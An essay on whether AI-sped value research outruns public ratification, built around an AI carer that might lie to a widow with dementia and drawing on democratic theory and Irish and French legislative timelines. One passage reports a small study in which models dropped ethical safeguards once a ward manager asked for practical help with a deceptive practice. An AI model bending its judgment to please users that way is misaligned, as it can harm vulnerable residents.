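# Public deliberation as a limit on AI-accelerated value research

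## The argument and its terms

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons through which the members of a society work out which rules they are willing to live under. It happens in hearings, consultations, election campaigns and ordinary argument, and it often takes years. Value research, a separate activity, studies what the rules ought to be. AI systems may soon do much of this research, including research into what AI systems themselves should value. If they make it far faster while deliberation keeps its old pace, answers that no public has accepted could accumulate. Whether this would happen, and what anyone should do about it, depends on a series of linked claims of different kinds.

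### A comforting lie in a nursing home

Suppose a public nursing home uses an AI system to talk with its residents. A woman with dementia asks the system where her husband is. He died several years ago. If the system tells her, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, then forget and ask again the next day. May it instead tell her that he is away for a few days with their son?

Human carers already give this kind of answer. *Care That Matters*, a study of dementia care, records almost the same exchange, in which a resident who had dressed to go out asked for her husband and a member of staff told her that he was at the cottage with their son. According to *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, many professional carers admit to lying even where their codes of practice forbid it. A care home in south-west France is now testing a telephone voice called Livana with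 seven of its 29 residents, according to Boursorama's *Compagnon artificiel, robot stimulateur... L’IA, au chevet des malades d’Alzheimer* (2026). One of them, an 83-year-old former farmer, chats for about ten minutes with an AI system that speaks as her grandson. The home's psychologist said that the families had consented, ETV Bharat's *French Care Facilities Tests New Technologies To Support Alzheimer's Patients* (2026) reports. The families' consent matters, but it is not the same as the residents' consent or the public's. Public bodies are also buying companion machines. New York's Office for the Aging has placed 900 of them in older people's homes, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

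Research could contribute a lot to the question of whether to tell a widow with dementia that her spouse has died, and the main arguments have already been made. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* weighs her right to information, and the respect shown by telling her, against the risk of repeated grief and worsening symptoms. *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* adds that even well-meant deception can deepen "social death", in which others stop treating a person as someone who can take part in a conversation. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports the views of 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers in Ireland. Everyone rejected lying with intent to deceive, but participants accepted a "good lie" if the carer knew the person and meant to ease distress.

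A machine may not be able to meet that condition. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that a robot would have to judge which residents still benefit from being reminded of the facts. They add that any one lie becomes less effective with use, so the robot would need the freedom to invent new ones. They do not say whether it should have that freedom. More research could narrow the question, for instance by measuring whether residents are calmer an hour or a month after hearing the truth, a fiction or a change of subject.

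It could also draft a rule, perhaps that the system may go along with a resident's false belief only if distraction has failed, the truth has distressed this particular resident before, and shortage of staff is not the reason, and that it must keep a record the family can read. AI systems can already do some of this work. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about the fake bus stops that some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait instead. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored all the answers, including its own, on seven ethical criteria, such as naming the deception and insisting on an assessment of the individual case. Asked neutrally, GPT-5 met all seven. When the questioner posed as an experienced ward manager who wanted help installing the bus stop, GPT-5's average fell to 4.0 and Mistral Large's fell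 from 6.0 to 0.2. The study is small, no human raters validated the scoring, and some of the drop may only reflect the switch from asking for an assessment to asking for practical help. The drop still matters because, in a real home, the person typing is more likely to be the ward manager than the resident.

None of this work can make it true that families, residents and voters have accepted the rule. A survey might find that 80% of families would accept it, which would be worth knowing, but those families would not yet have been asked to decide anything. Acceptance by residents is especially scarce. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* that others commonly make decisions about deception for people with dementia without negotiating with them.

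### The terms

*Value research* is work that produces and tests answers to questions about what is good, right or fair, including what AI systems should aim at. In the nursing home case, it covers studying the ethics of lying, measuring distress and drafting the rule.

*Legitimacy* is the standing that gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it even if they disagree with its content. A daughter who thinks her mother should always hear the truth may have reason to go along with the home's rule if she had a fair chance to argue against it, though philosophers disagree about where such reasons come from. *Ratification* is approval of an answer through a process that confers legitimacy. A council might vote on the rule after a consultation, or opinion might settle slowly without a vote, until most families expect the practice and few object. The *ratification gap* is the set of answers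 that research has made available but that still need ratification.

*Narrow alignment* means making an AI system do what its users or overseers intend, without settling wider questions of value. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's document on how its models should behave, gives an example of failure in which a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. People can recognize this mistake without a theory of the good. A narrowly aligned carer follows the home's instruction about lying, whatever it is. *Ambitious alignment* means making an AI system pursue a full account of what is good or of what humanity would want. An ambitiously aligned carer would weigh honesty against distress itself, using a method its developers would have had to supply or train into it.

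Real systems mix the two. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to generally follow the instructions of the businesses that deploy it, and also hopes that Claude will be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The same document more or less answers the nursing-home question. Claude should not tell even white lies, and by default it should never lead someone to believe that they are talking with a human, whatever the deploying business wants. Anthropic has serious reasons for this. People need to be able to trust increasingly influential systems, and a lie that looks kind in one conversation can damage trust across a great many. The answer may be correct, but it is a company's answer, and a home that builds on Claude adopts it before its residents or its voters have considered the matter.

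### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some value questions need ratification as well as a good answer.
2. Ratification includes steps that take human time.
3. AI shortens research much more than it shortens those steps.
4. So the ratification gap grows.
5. So society must speed up ratification, move it to another time or another agent, or hold back action until ratification catches up.

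The claim that some questions need ratification (1) is philosophical, and no measurement could settle it. An opponent would have to show either that a correct answer is enough or that such questions belong to private choice. On the first view, if the lie is right, the home should permit it, and the objectors are simply mistaken. On the second, each family decides for its own relative. The second view is somewhat plausible in the nursing home, given how much weight the Irish participants put on knowing the person. But leaving the choice to families is itself a rule in a public institution, and it binds a resident who may be unable to object. Claim (1) concerns only some value questions, so one convincing case would establish it.

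The claim that ratification takes human time (2) is partly conceptual and partly empirical. If ratifying a rule involves people hearing of it, thinking it over and coming to accept it, then it takes some time by definition, and only the amount is an empirical question. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, defends a strong version of the conceptual part. (The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps.) Suppose an AI system simulates a wiser version of a person and reports what that version would value. The report does not change what the person values now, but only informs a choice the person still has to make. Torges argues that handing the choice to an AI system does not avoid the problem, since someone must first choose which system.

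This seems right about changes in a person's deepest values, but it applies only partly to ratification, since the daughter can accept the home's rule without changing her values. A procedure would refute (2) outright if the people concerned regarded it as legitimate and it never required waiting for a human being. An example would be a vote that AI systems cast in seconds on the families' behalf.

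Claim (3), that AI shortens research much more than it shortens the human steps, is an empirical claim about a ratio. It would still hold if hearings became twice as fast, provided that research became ten times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the general pattern asymmetric acceleration and illustrates it with a thought experiment in which the technological change of the last century happens at the same pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Evidence that approval procedures shrink as fast as research does, or that value research speeds up less than expected, would count against (3).

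The chance that value research disappoints deserves more attention than it usually gets, because parts of the research are slow. Finding out whether nursing-home residents are calmer after a month takes a month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough and smaller ones where the work needs slow experiments, and the nursing-home question has parts of both kinds. Language models' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave three models reworded versions of the same moral scenario, held the ethical school fixed, translated the replies into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In the worst cases, 78% of the pairs contradicted each other. These were small models (the largest has 20 billion parameters), so the figure is a poor guide to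 the best current systems. But a conclusion that changes with the phrasing is not yet an available answer, and if humans have to do the checking, some of the time saved is lost.

The growth of the gap (4) is arithmetic, and it needs slightly more than (3) to go through. Let *a* be the number of questions a year for which research delivers an answer that needs ratification, and let *r* be *throughput*, the number of questions ratified in a year. The gap changes each year by

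*a* − *r*

Suppose research delivers *a* questions a year, the public could ratify *r*, and AI multiplies research by ten and ratification by two. If *a* and *r* both start at 10, the gap grows by 100 − 20 = 80 questions a year. If *a* starts at 1 and *r* at 10, research delivers 10 a year against a capacity of 20, and no lasting backlog forms. So (4) depends on a further assumption, that research either already supplies as much as publics can approve or will do so once AI has multiplied it. Throughput also differs from *latency*, the time one question takes from first proposal to ratification. Even if each question takes five years, the gap could stay small if a society can work on enough questions at once.

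The last step (5) is a practical claim about which options exist, so a missing option would refute it. An obvious candidate is to act on unratified answers and accept the loss of legitimacy. Something like this happens whenever a developer's default determines what the widow hears. Defenders of (5) must explain why this is worse than the three options they list, especially waiting. Waiting has a drawback, because the widow keeps asking and the system has to respond somehow. Telling the truth, changing the subject and staying silent are all policies, though changing the subject probably rules out the least. Postponing the decision also has limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that will arrive before any AI system is fit to solve them, and agreements, such as those to share power, that may only be feasible before the acceleration starts.

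### Slow now, necessarily slow, rightly slow

Much confusion about (2) and (3) comes from treating three claims as one: that deliberation is slow now, that it cannot be made faster, and that it should not be made faster.

Deliberation is slow under existing procedures. Suppose the council responsible for the home needs eighteen months to approve the rule on lying. Much of that time may go to notice periods, translation, officials reading submissions and everyone waiting for the next committee meeting. The eighteen months are therefore weak evidence of how long the same decision would take under a redesigned procedure.

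To show that deliberation cannot be made faster, one has to examine each step separately, because the obstacles are very different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* traces the lag in human decision-making to both the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions. A council can vote to meet more often, but it cannot make a person think faster or give them a year's experience of a new practice in a week.

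The claim that deliberation should not be made faster is a value judgment, and it matters only where deliberation can be made faster. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, show how easily it turns into a claim that faster deliberation is impossible. They call deliberation "inherently slow" and write that the work of understanding other people and updating one's beliefs "cannot be compressed without sacrificing the preference transformation" that gives deliberation its democratic value. Taken literally, this means that the work could be compressed but the result would be worth less. It also applies to only part of the procedure, since much of their paper is about tasks that AI could take over or speed up: summarising thousands of contributions, grouping opinions, translating as people speak, and moderating. They argue that AI should make information easier to get and leave the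 thinking alone.

The three claims have different implications for the choice in (5). If deliberation is merely slow now, reform could close most of the gap, and the problem is temporary. If some steps have a minimum length, speeding up the others helps only until that minimum is reached, after which society has to move ratification or hold back. If speed is possible but damaging, faster ratification loses some of what ratification was meant to provide. A language model might help the daughter hear about the rule and sign her agreement in a single evening. If she decides a month later that she was rushed, the home still has her signature, but she has less reason to accept the rule than her signing would suggest.

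## Why a correct answer is not yet a legitimate one

The daughter who signed in a single evening may have signed a good rule. If so, it is not obvious what her agreement added. Philosophers disagree fundamentally about this. Nino observes in *The constitution of deliberative democracy* that almost no thinker denies that democracy is the only legitimate way to govern a society, but that they agree little about what makes it legitimate. Claim (1), that some value questions need ratification as well as a good answer, is true on some of their accounts and false on others. The accounts also differ on the role of time. A long process might be part of what makes a decision legitimate, or only evidence that somebody listened, or an incidental result of how often committees meet.

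### A forecaster that is never wrong

Suppose the council has an infallible forecast of the exact rule on AI carers that the public would adopt after ten years of debate. The rule resembles the draft rule for the nursing home, which requires the system to try distraction first, forbids lying to save on staff, and requires a record for the family. It adds one condition that only the ten years of debate would have produced: the system may go along with a resident's false belief only if she had said, while she could still decide, that she would not mind. The council could pass this rule tonight, but would it be legitimate to do so?

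The forecast predicts what people would adopt, which may differ from what is right, since a public can argue for ten years and settle on a bad rule. It also describes a debate held without any forecast, but if the council published it, some people would defer to it and others would resent it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) opens with Dostoevsky's version of the complaint: "Who wants to want according to a little table?" The public will also be a different set of people in ten years, since most of the home's present residents will have died.

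Crude versions of the forecaster already exist. Revel and Pénigaud describe language-model systems that predict how individuals would rate a collective statement. They also describe proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies (bodies of residents chosen by lot) and align powerful AI systems with the result. A perfect forecaster is easier to think about because its accuracy is not in doubt, which leaves only the question of whether a prediction can substitute for a decision.

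### The will that nobody has yet

The French political theorist Bernard Manin gave the classic reason why a correct answer is not enough for legitimacy. In *On Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, a 1985 essay published in English in 1987, he argued against Rousseau's picture of a general will that exists before anyone debates. People come to politics with incomplete and conflicting wants, and they find out what they want partly by hearing objections. So a decision is legitimate because it results from the deliberation of all, and matching a will that people already had is not enough. Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, describes this as a move from wills that form before deliberation to wills that form through it.

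On this view the council may not impose the rule tonight, because the will that would justify it does not exist yet and the forecaster only predicts what it would be. A surgeon who knows for certain that a patient would consent after an hour's conversation still has to have the conversation. Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar conclusion about real systems. They hold that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure that produces it, so predictions of it should guide people without binding them.

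An impatient council could find some support in Manin's own text, though. Niesen reports that, in the 1987 article, deliberation yields what voters would have liked to say and do had they known the contrary evidence earlier. The council could infer that in ten years people will wish they had adopted the rule today, and that is some reason to adopt it now. A daughter who trusts the forecaster has learned that she, or people like her, would come to accept the rule, and she can sensibly give that weight, as she might the word of a friend who has been through the same thing. This gives her reason to think the rule is tolerable, but it does not show that the council treated her properly, and she would still be living under a rule whose supporting arguments she has never heard.

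Manin's view requires far less than ten years. Niesen stresses that Manin's model is adversarial and owes much to ancient Athens. Speakers attack each other's proposals in front of an audience, and the listeners weigh the arguments privately and vote, without needing to discuss them with one another. A hearing in which 500 relatives and residents each spoke for three minutes would take 25 hours, but one with two speakers on each side could take an evening, because all 500 people can weigh the arguments at the same time. So the daughter's single evening might have been enough for Manin, provided that somebody had used part of it to argue against the rule.

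Jürgen Habermas, the other main source of deliberative views, leaves slightly more room for a forecast. In *Between Facts and Norms* he holds that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. A forecast can bear on this test because the test is hypothetical, but the match is poor, since a forecast that the public would adopt the rule might mean that only 70% would support it. For laws, Habermas adds that legitimacy depends on an actual legislative process, open to argument from the wider public. The forecast may be evidence that the rule would pass the first test, but it is not a legislative process, so he too would refuse to accept it as a substitute for one. Unlike Manin, he thinks of debate as a way of finding out which reasons hold up, so he could welcome the forecast as a proposal that already meets objections nobody has raised yet.

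For both of them, an answer becomes legitimate through something people do. Doing it takes time, but taking longer does not by itself make it more thorough.

### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's *epistemic proceduralism*, which he sets out in *Democratic Authority* (2008), gives correct answers a bigger role without making them sufficient. He holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that tends to find the right answer more often than chance would and can be justified in terms every reasonable person could accept. The particular decision may still be wrong. In his jury example, a conviction has legal force even if the jury made a mistake, while a neighbour who knows the defendant is guilty may not lock him up. A neighbour who thinks his knowledge entitles him to do so commits what Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the inference from knowing better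 to having the right to rule.

The forecaster makes this harder to defend, because it predicts what the jury itself would say. Yet most people would still want a trial even if the jury were certain to convict. On Estlund's view, this is because the authority comes from the procedure, and nobody has carried it out. So the council may not impose the rule tonight. However, his view also implies that relying on the forecaster might itself count as an acceptable procedure if no reasonable person could object to it. In practice, people would have plenty to object to, such as who controls the forecaster and whether its record extends to questions like this one. At the least, the council would first have to get approval for using it, and the same problem arises with AI delegates (systems that judge or vote on a person's behalf).

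On Estlund's view, a public that argues for longer may find more of the mistakes in a proposal, and where it does, the longer procedure has a better claim to legitimacy. But he would have no reason to prefer a ten-year procedure to a ten-week one that was just as reliable and just as acceptable.

### Seeing that one counts as an equal

Thomas Christiano cares less about whether the procedure finds the truth. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and that each person's judgment leans towards her own interests and experience. Each person therefore has a strong interest in living under institutions that treat her as an equal and in being able to see that they do. He calls this *public equality* and argues that, when people disagree, it requires an equal say in collective decisions.

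Even if the forecaster's model of the ten-year debate gave every citizen equal weight, Christiano would still object, because the daughter cannot see that. She can see only that some officials trusted a machine's account of her future opinions over her present ones. McBride makes a related point in *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation*, arguing that to own a decision democratically, people have to think of themselves as taking part in a collective agency, and here nobody has taken part. If the elected council openly debated the forecast and voted on it after people had had a fair chance to speak, the objection would lose most of its force, even if the process took only a few weeks.

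Discussion also matters on this account. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) draws on Christiano's earlier work for the claim that discussion helps people understand their own interests and those of others. A person who has not had time to work out what she would lose gets less from an equal vote.

This view ties legitimacy to time more closely than the others do, because the same deadline gives people unequal say. A one-week consultation on the AI carer favours the company that sells it, which has a lawyer and a prepared submission, over a night-shift care worker or a son who lives abroad and hears about it on day six. So if public equality is what matters, consultations should, within reason, run long enough for the people with the least spare time to take part.

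### When good results suffice

Richard Arneson rejects the assumption these refusals share. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people. Power is justified by how well it protects everyone's more fundamental rights, and democracy is legitimate where it does this better over time than any feasible alternative. On this view, if the forecast rule is the best available and acting on forecasts works well in general, the council may impose it tonight. Delay matters only because it leaves people's rights less well protected in the meantime.

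The forecaster, however, gives Arneson less than he needs, because it predicts which rule people would adopt and he wants the rule with the best results. A rule that survives ten years of criticism is probably better than one a committee wrote last week, but people have lived contentedly with terrible rules for centuries. Arneson would prefer an oracle that identified the best rule. Manin would treat the oracle's answer only as one more contribution to the debate. Anyone who calls an AI system's answer "what we would agree to after reflection" should say whether they think the system is a forecaster or an oracle.

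The usual complaint against instrumentalism is that people disagree about what a good result is, and the nursing home case shows how deep the disagreement can go. One family wants the widow calm, and another thinks that deceiving her is a harm even if she never finds out. Arneson replies that disagreement does not make all the answers equally good. His stronger point is that respecting the daughter may harm other people, and he asks why the widow should grieve every morning so that her daughter can have a say.

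That reply seems decisive for some rules and weak for others. If residents were injuring themselves after hearing a particular message from the machine, the council should stop the message at once and hold the hearing later. But when thoughtful people defend both of two ways of treating a person, as with a kind fiction and a gentle truth, getting the better one in place this year matters much less, and the people who must live with the choice have a stronger claim to take part in it. One can hold both views. Marmor (2003), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, says that democracies contain many goods that people value both for themselves and for what they lead to. Claim (1) survives only for rules that bind people in common, on which they reasonably disagree, and where waiting does not do grave harm. A committed instrumentalist will reject even this narrower claim, and no argument here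 forces him to accept it.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* contrasts aggregating preferences with forming citizens, and cites Tocqueville's defence of juries. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility. A council that took its rules from the forecaster would also miss this practice in taking responsibility. This is a good argument against routinely governing by forecast, but a poor one against adopting a single forecast rule, because people can get the same practice from deciding something else.

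### Why people who lose accept the result

The public that adopts the rule in ten years will not be unanimous. Suppose the vote would be 70 to 30, and the minority includes a son who thinks any lie to his mother is an insult. He loses either way. *Losers' consent* is the willingness of people like him to accept and obey a result they still think is wrong. Losers do not always give it. La Vie des idées describes medieval church elections in which beaten candidates and their supporters declared themselves the winners, or elected a rival bishop or an anti-pope.

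Notice gives the son time to find out what the council proposes and who else objects. Without it, he has no chance to take part in the argument. Notice also removes the grievance that the council acted behind his back, which is separate from any objection to lying to the elderly.

A hearing makes the majority face his objection, and sometimes they change the rule because of it, perhaps by exempting residents who have always insisted on the truth. Manin argues in a later essay that debating the case for and against a decision shows the minority respect even if the majority changes nothing. Niesen contrasts Manin with Rousseau, who under certain conditions asked the losers of a vote to admit that they had been mistaken. In Manin's account, the losers can go on thinking they were right, which makes the decision much easier to accept.

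Habermas treats a majority decision as a pause in a discussion that the minority may resume, so a defeat is only provisional. The best-known example of why this matters comes from Athens. Cosmos Institute lists the vote to slaughter the population of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, among the Athenian Assembly's grimmer acts. According to Thucydides, the Athenians had second thoughts overnight, debated the matter again the next day, narrowly reversed the decision, and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to stop the first order from being carried out. The Assembly later condemned the generals who had commanded at Arginusae and came to regret that too, but the generals were already dead.

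Only notice and the hearing have to come before the decision. A right to reopen doesn't delay the decision and may even justify making it faster, because a mistake will do less harm. But it helps only if somebody can still undo the mistake. A review after two years may find that the son was right, but it will be too late for his mother if she has died by then.

Under the forecaster's rule the son gets none of the three. The council could offer him a hearing afterwards, which is better than nothing, but he would be asking people to abandon a rule they believe the public is certain to approve. He might accept the rule out of resignation, or because he has no other home to move his mother to. Acceptance is therefore only evidence of legitimacy, since people can submit to an illegitimate rule or reject a legitimate one because they are bad losers.

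### What the theorists of political time show

A separate group of writers has argued that democracy has its own pace and that modern life now moves faster. The most relevant here are the American political theorists Sheldon Wolin and William Scheuerman and the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, collects their main statements. Wolin wrote in 1997 that political time was "out of synch" with the pace of the economy and culture, which are both driven by innovation and replacement. Rosa says that as the economy and technology accelerate, politics has less time to decide each issue. He concludes from this, according to the University of Erfurt's *Hartmut Rosa presents a working paper on 'Resonant Sovereignty?'*, that sovereignty is a plausible idea only as long as politics can set or follow the pace of social life.

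If Wolin and Rosa are right, there is a mismatch of speeds, but it would exist whether politics was unable to go faster or had not tried. Their arguments therefore lend some support to claim (3), that other things accelerate more than public decisions do, and almost none to the claim that public decisions have to be slow. The mismatch is also less general than they suggest. Saward notes that governments sometimes successfully regulate fast-moving investment and fail to cope with ageing populations and global warming, which develop over decades. In *SLOMODEMO*, van Kersbergen complains that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision.

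Scheuerman comes closer to an argument for necessity. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, he finds throughout liberal thought the assumption that a fairly large group must proceed without hurry if it is to consider a wide range of views and interests in a sophisticated way. On this assumption, a legislature earns its special standing by taking its time, so one that rushes gives up the quality that justified its power. He quotes Hamilton's remark in the *Federalist* that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit".

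At the end of the same article, though, Scheuerman questions the assumption. The writers who formed it lived when representatives spent days travelling to meet and news could take months to arrive. With fast travel and instant communication, he concludes, the link between popular deliberation and slowness is no longer self-evident. He leaves open whether people can think well at the new speed. IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* quotes a later remark of his that liberal democracy, as it has worked in recent decades, has depended on a slow passage of time.

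The part of his case that still holds is the warning that demands for speed tend to move power towards presidents and ministers, because they can act faster than parliaments, or at least people believe they can. A council leader who imposed the forecast rule tonight would be a small example. This is a reason not to speed up deliberation by cutting people out, but it is not an objection to helping the same people finish sooner.

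The Brooklyn Rail (2017) offers a purely conceptual argument. It usefully distinguishes slowness that is a symptom of democracy's malfunction from slowness that is a feature of its design, then appeals to Aristotle for the view that fast deliberation is not deliberation at all. Aristotle is more cautious. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he separates deliberating from guessing well, which is quick and involves no reasoning, and he repeats the common advice to deliberate slowly and act quickly. But he also remarks that one person may reach a conclusion after long deliberation and another quickly, and that length alone does not make deliberation good. A quick debate can therefore still be deliberation, but the forecaster's answer is a guess in Aristotle's sense because it gives the public a conclusion without any public reasoning.

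### The same exchange, only faster

If legitimacy comes from an informed, free and equal exchange of reasons, then a faster exchange that is just as informed, free and equal is just as legitimate. Two councils might adopt the same rule on the AI carer. The first takes ten years, and for most of that time nobody discusses the proposal. The second takes ten weeks, during which everyone who wants to take part hears the case on both sides, has time to answer it and votes. None of the views above gives a reason to prefer the first council. Defenders of slow democracy should concede this. Saward in effect does so when he treats tempo as a matter of design and suggests building in pauses for public comment, pilot projects or a second referendum. These pauses are worthwhile because of what people can do during them.

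The concession has a limit, because "informed", "free" and "equal" describe people, and people need time to meet the description. Suppose a participant needs *t* hours to learn about the question, listen to the other side and make up her mind, and has *h* hours a week to give to it. Suppose also that people want to watch the rule in use for *w* weeks before they commit themselves. She will be ready after

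*t*/*h* + *w* weeks

If the night-shift worker needs 12 hours and has one hour a week, she needs 12 weeks plus the trial. Her employer could cut that to three weeks plus the trial by releasing her for four hours a week, but she would still spend 12 hours. A clearer explanation might reduce the hours too, though not to zero on a deliberative view, because someone who has considered nothing has not yet formed a will for the procedure to express. On Christiano's view, she may decline to spend any hours at all, since he requires only that she have the opportunity, but nobody else may decide for her that she would have declined.

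So public deliberation has a minimum length, which depends on the people who want a say, especially those who need the most time. It may be weeks for a rule about lying in one nursing home and much longer for a question that requires people to rethink what they owe to machines. The theory doesn't specify a number of years, and instrumentalists recognise no minimum beyond the time needed for good results.

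Participants' circumstances can also limit how long a consultation should last. The 14 people with memory problems whose views Casey and colleagues reported could explain what kind of lie they would accept from a carer. Ten years later, few of them would probably be able to. A ten-year consultation with people like them would have to finish with relatives speaking in their place, so it would be less legitimate for those most affected by a rule on such lies than a three-month one that could include them.

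## How long public procedures take, and what sets the time

The hours and weeks in the night-shift worker's case were invented, but real procedures leave dated records. These can provide evidence for or against claim (2), that ratification includes steps that take human time. As with the council's eighteen months, the total time matters less than how it was spent and whether anyone would mind losing it.

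### Five uses of time

Staff work covers drafting, reading submissions, translating, hiring venues and writing reports. Its length depends on the number of staff and their tools, so it is the easiest part to shorten. AI systems can already read public comments in bulk, but some checking is still needed because the official responsible for a text has to know what is in it.

A legal waiting period is the minimum time that a law requires between one step of a procedure and the next. A legislature can usually change it, but a sensible legislature would not set it at zero, because people need time to hear about a proposal and respond.

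Participants' hours are the time that citizens or legislators spend listening to evidence, arguing and voting. Like the worker's twelve hours, this time has a minimum set by what the participants need, and organisers can't lower it by packing the schedule more tightly.

Questions queue while they wait for a place on an agenda, the end of a recess or an election. The minimum wait for any single question is close to zero, because a parliament can take it up first, but the other questions then wait longer.

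Political blocking happens when people who can hold up a decision do so because they dislike the likely outcome. Better tools do little about it. It lasts until the blockers lose a vote, a court case or their seats, or change their minds, which may never happen.

One stretch of time often serves several purposes, so sorting the dates below takes some judgment.

### Ireland: 29 months and 80 hours

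In 1983 Irish voters added an article to their constitution that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. In July 2016 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set up a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chair to consider five subjects. The Citizens' Assembly's *Terms of Reference* list abortion, ageing, climate change, fixed-term parliaments and the conduct of referendums. The assembly had to consider abortion before the other four.

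The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, to chair the Assembly on 29 July 2016. It first met on 15 October and voted on the weekend of 22 and 23 April 2017 (Oireachtas 2017). In testimony to a parliamentary committee that September (Oireachtas 2017), Laffoy said the members had spent five weekends on abortion, heard 25 experts and 17 campaign and representative groups, and worked together for 80 hours, besides reading at home. The Assembly received more than 13,000 submissions, more than the members could be expected to read, so the staff drew a random sample and set aside time to discuss it.

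Laffoy had planned four weekends, but in January she added a fifth to avoid rushing the voting into half a day. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017), the members used the extra time to revise two of the draft ballot papers before voting on them. They split 51 to 38 on one of these, which asked what should replace the article. The gaps between weekends were also useful because they gave staff time to find people who could answer the questions members raised at each meeting.

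The Assembly also gave the government a reason to wait. In October 2016 Ruth Coppinger, an opposition member, asked the lower house to give a repeal bill its second reading. The Oireachtas' *Thirty-fifth Amendment of the Constitution (Repeal of the Eighth Amendment) Bill 2016* (2016) records that the health minister proposed that the house decline until the Assembly had reported. The months in which the Assembly met were therefore partly deliberation and partly postponement, and it is impossible to tell from the dates how much of the time was due to each.

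The report reached parliament on 29 June 2017, just before the summer. A parliamentary committee held its first public session on 20 September and recommended removing the article on 20 December, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). The government introduced the amendment on 7 March 2018, and both houses had passed it by 28 March, three weeks later. The Oireachtas' *Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Act 2018* (2018) shows that the lower house completed the last three of its five stages in a single day.

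Polling day came 58 days later, on 25 May. The Irish Statute Book's *Referendum Act, 1994* (1994) allows 30 to 90 days between the ministerial order setting the date and the vote. About two-thirds of voters chose repeal, but the president did not sign the amendment until 18 September. The Irish News' *Eighth Amendment officially removed from the Irish constitution* (2018) attributes the delay to legal challenges. In the last challenge, a Dublin woman alleged errors in the electoral register and objected to ministers' role in the Yes campaign. On 7 September the Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal, according to Newstalk's *Supreme Court refuses to hear final challenge to abortion referendum result* (2018).

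Before the referendum, the health department published an outline of the bill that would replace the old rule, so that voters would know what a Yes would lead to. The final law kept the outline's main elements (Oireachtas, 2021). The government introduced the full bill nine days after the president signed the amendment. It became law on 20 December 2018, and services began in January 2019.

The process took 874 days, or about 29 months, from Laffoy's appointment to the statute. Settling the question took much longer, because people had already been campaigning against the 1983 article for decades.

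### France: a bill promised for the summer

President Macron chose a similar route for assisted dying. A convention of 184 people chosen by lot first met on 9 December 2022 and adopted its report on 2 April 2023, after 27 days of debate in nine sessions. The next day he promised a bill by the end of that summer, according to CESE's *Convention Citoyenne fin de vie* (2023). (CESE is the state advisory council that ran the convention.)

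The government presented its bill in April 2024, more than half a year late. The National Assembly was still debating it in June when Macron dissolved the chamber, and the bill lapsed. Olivier Falorni, a member of the new Assembly, introduced another in March 2025, and the Assembly approved it that May. The Senate did not take it up until January 2026, after a government had fallen and the budget had taken up much of the agenda.

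The Senate then rejected it. Atlasinfo's *Fin de vie* reports three rejections in all. Under the French constitution, the Senate can delay an ordinary law but cannot veto it. If a joint committee of the two chambers fails and each chamber reads the text again, the government may let the Assembly make the final decision. Entrevue's *Fin de vie* reports that the joint committee failed and that the Assembly approved the text again on 30 June. The final vote was on 15 July 2026, with 291 in favour, 241 against and 29 abstaining.

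The Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect, received five requests to review this one, including one from the prime minister, whose coalition disagreed about the law. Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* (2026) reports that the Council upheld the text with some reservations on 14 August and that the official journal published it on 19 August. Doctors still could not act on it until the government issued decrees. 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target.

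The French process lasted 44 months from the convention's first meeting to publication, and the convention took less than four of them. Government hesitation, an election, a crowded agenda and opposition from the upper house accounted for most of the rest.

### US rule-making: the comment period is the short part

Federal agencies write much of American regulation under powers that Congress has given them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The act sets no minimum comment period, but a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases.

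These intervals make up very little of the total time. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. A 60-day comment period is about 4% of four years. The same office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined 58 standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found that they took more than seven years on average. It attributed the length to added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding standard of proof that courts apply to OSHA's evidence.

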